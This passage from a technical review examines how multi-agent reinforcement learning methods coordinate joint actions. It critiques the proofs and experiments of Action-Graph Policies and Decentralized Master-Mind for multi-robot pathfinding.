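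BPPO was also initially the only one of the four to find the best joint action in the climbing game. But the ordered version of MAPPO found it too once Li and colleagues converted the earlier agents' actions into longer vectors before feeding them to the network. The failure came from how the network received the actions, and fixing it did not require feedback from later agents.

### Messages before acting

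Many teams exchange messages about what they see and then act simultaneously. Let xᵢ be everything agent i knows after the exchange, including the messages it has received. If each agent then draws its action separately, the joint policy is

π(**a** | **x**) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

A joint policy that uses messages is still a product, although each factor may depend on much more information. If the messages are fixed functions of the agents' observations, the joint policy is also a product for any given set of observations. In the imitation loss from Vyaltsev and colleagues, messages can reduce the part due to missing information but not the total correlation, which is why they did not help the older methods in the corridor.

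Messages can create dependence if they contain random choices. If robot 1 sends the result of a coin flip, both robots can use it like a common seed. Random messages can also distinguish identical agents. For example, each of ten robots can draw a number between 0 and 65,535 and send it to the others. The robot with the largest number takes charging bay 1, the next takes bay 2, and so on. All ten robots can run the same program, and one exchange solves the permutation game unless two robots draw the same number, which happens about once in 1,500 attempts.

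Jain and colleagues suggest that agents without a common seed can create one by sharing their individual seeds and adding them up. The sum is the same for every agent, so it doesn't distinguish identical agents, although the separate seeds could have.

The table shows the effect of each method in the XOR game. The third column gives the best win rate for two agents with the same policy, the same initial observation and no index. The last column gives the largest entropy that a team with an index can have while winning every game.

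| Method | Shared while running | Best win rate without index | Largest entropy with index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate draws** | Nothing | 50% | 0 bits |
| **Common seed** | A seed, once | 50% | 1 bit |
| **Exchange of observations** | Observations, every step | 50% | 0 bits |
| **Ordered choice** | Actions, every step | 100% | 1 bit |
| **Exchange of random numbers** | One number per agent | Almost 100% | 1 bit |

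### Action-Graph Policies

Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed Action-Graph Policies (AGP) so that agents can take each other's options into account while still choosing simultaneously. AGP builds a graph with one node for each agent-action pair, or 50 nodes for the ten warehouse robots. A shared network encodes each node from the agent's observation and the action. Two attention layers then update each node using information from all the others. Each agent averages the results for its own nodes into a vector κᵢ, the *coordination context*, and picks the action with the highest value Qᵢ(oᵢ, κᵢ, a).

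In AGP, every agent's choice can depend on every agent's observation, so agents are no longer restricted to local information and only the final choice remains decentralised. The attention layers compare all pairs of nodes, 2,500 pairs for ten robots and 250,000 for a hundred. Gupta and colleagues count this computation only once per step for the whole team. On separate robots, either each robot would have to repeat it or one computer would have to do it for all of them.

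#### What the proofs establish

The coordination context is a fixed function of the observations, so given those observations, AGP's joint policy is still a product of the agents' individual policies. AGP can remove the loss from missing information, but it cannot reduce total correlation. One of the paper's proofs has AGP pick one of N agents uniformly at random to act, although the agents observe nothing. The proof assumes that the attention layers can compute a random choice from constant inputs, but these layers are deterministic, so AGP would need a common random seed. AGP as tested also shares its networks and uses no agent index, so two agents with the same observation and history get the same context and action values.

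Gupta and colleagues' first theorem states that some tasks have a deterministic optimal joint policy that independent policies cannot represent. Their proof starts with a game in which two agents must choose the same action. They acknowledge that independent policies can solve this game by always choosing 0. They then add a coin that neither agent sees, and the supposedly optimal policy depends on that coin. This is not a joint policy as the paper defines it, because actions may depend only on the agents' observations.

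The theorem is true, and the game with two private bits proves it. The rule "both output x XOR y" is deterministic and always wins, but neither agent can follow it using only its own bit. The cause is local information. If every agent sees all the observations, any deterministic joint policy is a product, because each agent can follow its own part of the rule. The loss in the paper's drone example comes from tied probabilities. The product form causes the loss only in the task of choosing one agent uniformly at random, and separate policies can still earn the full reward there.

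A second theorem, on value decomposition, uses an example in which two agents earn 3 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and −1 otherwise. The proof splits these payoffs into a value for each agent's own action and a term for the pair of actions. The individual values favour action 1, so agents that ignore the pair term both choose 1 and earn 2. Independent policies could play (0, 0) and earn 3. The example shows that agents can choose badly if they ignore part of the learned value, but it does not show a limit on what independent policies can do.

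#### What the experiments measure

In the task where the two of six agents with the highest private numbers must act, Gupta and colleagues give 32.9% as an upper limit for independent policies, assuming that every agent acts with the same probability. The coordination graph of Böhmer and colleagues scored 45.0%. Gupta and colleagues attribute this partly to randomness and finite samples, but a simpler explanation is that the graph's agents exchange messages before acting, so the limit does not apply.

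AGP also succeeded about 96% of the time when the team was penalised if two agents with similar numbers both acted. Removing the graph's connections between agents lowered performance to about the level of independent methods. The AGP paper takes this as evidence that dependence between actions is essential. But the same connections carry the other agents' private numbers, so the test cannot separate the effect of dependence from the effect of shared information. Giving the independent baselines all six numbers would be a more informative comparison.

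AGP had the highest final return in all six particle worlds that Gupta and colleagues tested. Several of these worlds test how well agents communicate private information. In one, a speaker knows which landmark is the target and must tell a listener that can move. AGP passes the speaker's encoded observation directly to the listener, so the speaker does not have to learn what to say.

### Decentralized Master-Mind

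Vyaltsev and colleagues' method, Decentralized Master-Mind (DMM), lets robots on a grid exchange provisional choices before they move. Each robot observes the 11-by-11 cells around it and communicates with up to 12 others within five cells. All robots run the same network. At every step, they go through the following procedure:

1. Each robot starts with a random *intent*, a list of one number per action.
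2. It sends its neighbours a message that combines the current intent with features the network has learned to send.
3. The network turns the robot's observation and the messages into action probabilities, from which the robot draws a *vote*.
4. The robot moves its intent a quarter of the way towards that vote. Steps 2 to 4 run four times.
5. The robot takes the action with the highest number in its final intent.

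The four votes carry weights of 0.11, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.25, from first to last, so the final action is close to a weighted majority vote. The random draws enter the messages, so one robot's later votes can depend on what another drew earlier. Each robot's computation does not depend on the number of robots, but every step takes four rounds of radio messages.

In the corridor where either of two robots can go first, DMM produced a valid pair of actions 83.7% of the time with two rounds, 94.8% with four, 99.6% with eight and 99.9% with twelve. Training used only four rounds. With twelve rounds, one robot went first in 53% of the samples and the other in 47%, so the improvement did not come from settling on one solution.

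A simple hand-written rule would do about as well. The robots could announce their choices before moving and draw again until the choices differ, as in the repeated XOR game. Failed attempts would cause no collisions, and the robots would agree on a valid pair with probability 75% after two rounds, 93.8% after four, 99.6% after eight and almost 100% after twelve. DMM's advantage is that it learns such behaviour from examples and can apply it to situations with many robots and no obvious rule.

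The architecture alone is not enough for the network to learn this. During training, the researchers replaced many of the robots' votes with the expert's action, and kept doing so 80% of the time until the end. When they cut this share to zero early in training, only 50.1% of the pairs were valid, the same as for separate draws. With expert votes, a neighbour's intent indicates which of the two solutions the recording contains, so the network can learn to match it. Without them, the intents are probably too noisy at first to be useful.

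Vyaltsev and colleagues also changed the messages of a trained network in crowded mazes. Removing the learned features had little effect, but removing the intents sharply reduced the success rate in large teams. So did sending the initial random intent in every round instead of the updated one. The trained robots evidently rely on seeing how each other's intents change from round to round.

#### Results with larger teams

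After imitation learning, DMM is improved with MICPO, a reinforcement learning method without a critic. For each training scenario, MICPO runs three groups of 24 episodes, and the episodes in a group start every step from the same random intents. It scores each episode relative to the others in its group, based on how long the robots took to reach their goals and how often something blocked them. The update clips each vote's ratio separately, as MAPPO does for each action.

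The closest comparison is with LC-MAPF, an earlier method with the same main architecture and number of parameters, which samples each agent's action independently after the agents exchange messages. With 192 robots in a warehouse, DMM with MICPO completed every test and LC-MAPF completed 93.8%. With 256 robots on city maps, DMM with MICPO completed 92.2% and LC-MAPF completed 80.5%. Part of the gap comes from the extra reinforcement learning, which LC-MAPF did not receive. With imitation learning alone, DMM was still generally better, but the margin varied and was sometimes small.

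DMM solved 1,598 of 1,600 tasks from a standard benchmark with up to 8,000 robots, while the best search-based planner solved 1,569. In these tests, a collision shield checked the robots' proposed moves and changed those that conflicted. The system as a whole was centralised because the shield uses the positions of all robots.

In the largest experiment, 1,048,576 robots moved through mazes with 2,304 cells on each side. A smaller version of DMM brought every robot to its goal in all four mazes, taking more than four hours on average. With the same shield but simple shortest-path preferences instead of the learned proposals, only 89% of the robots were at their goals when the time limit expired. The learned proposals therefore mattered even with a shield, but the experiment does not show how many collisions a million robots would have without a shield.
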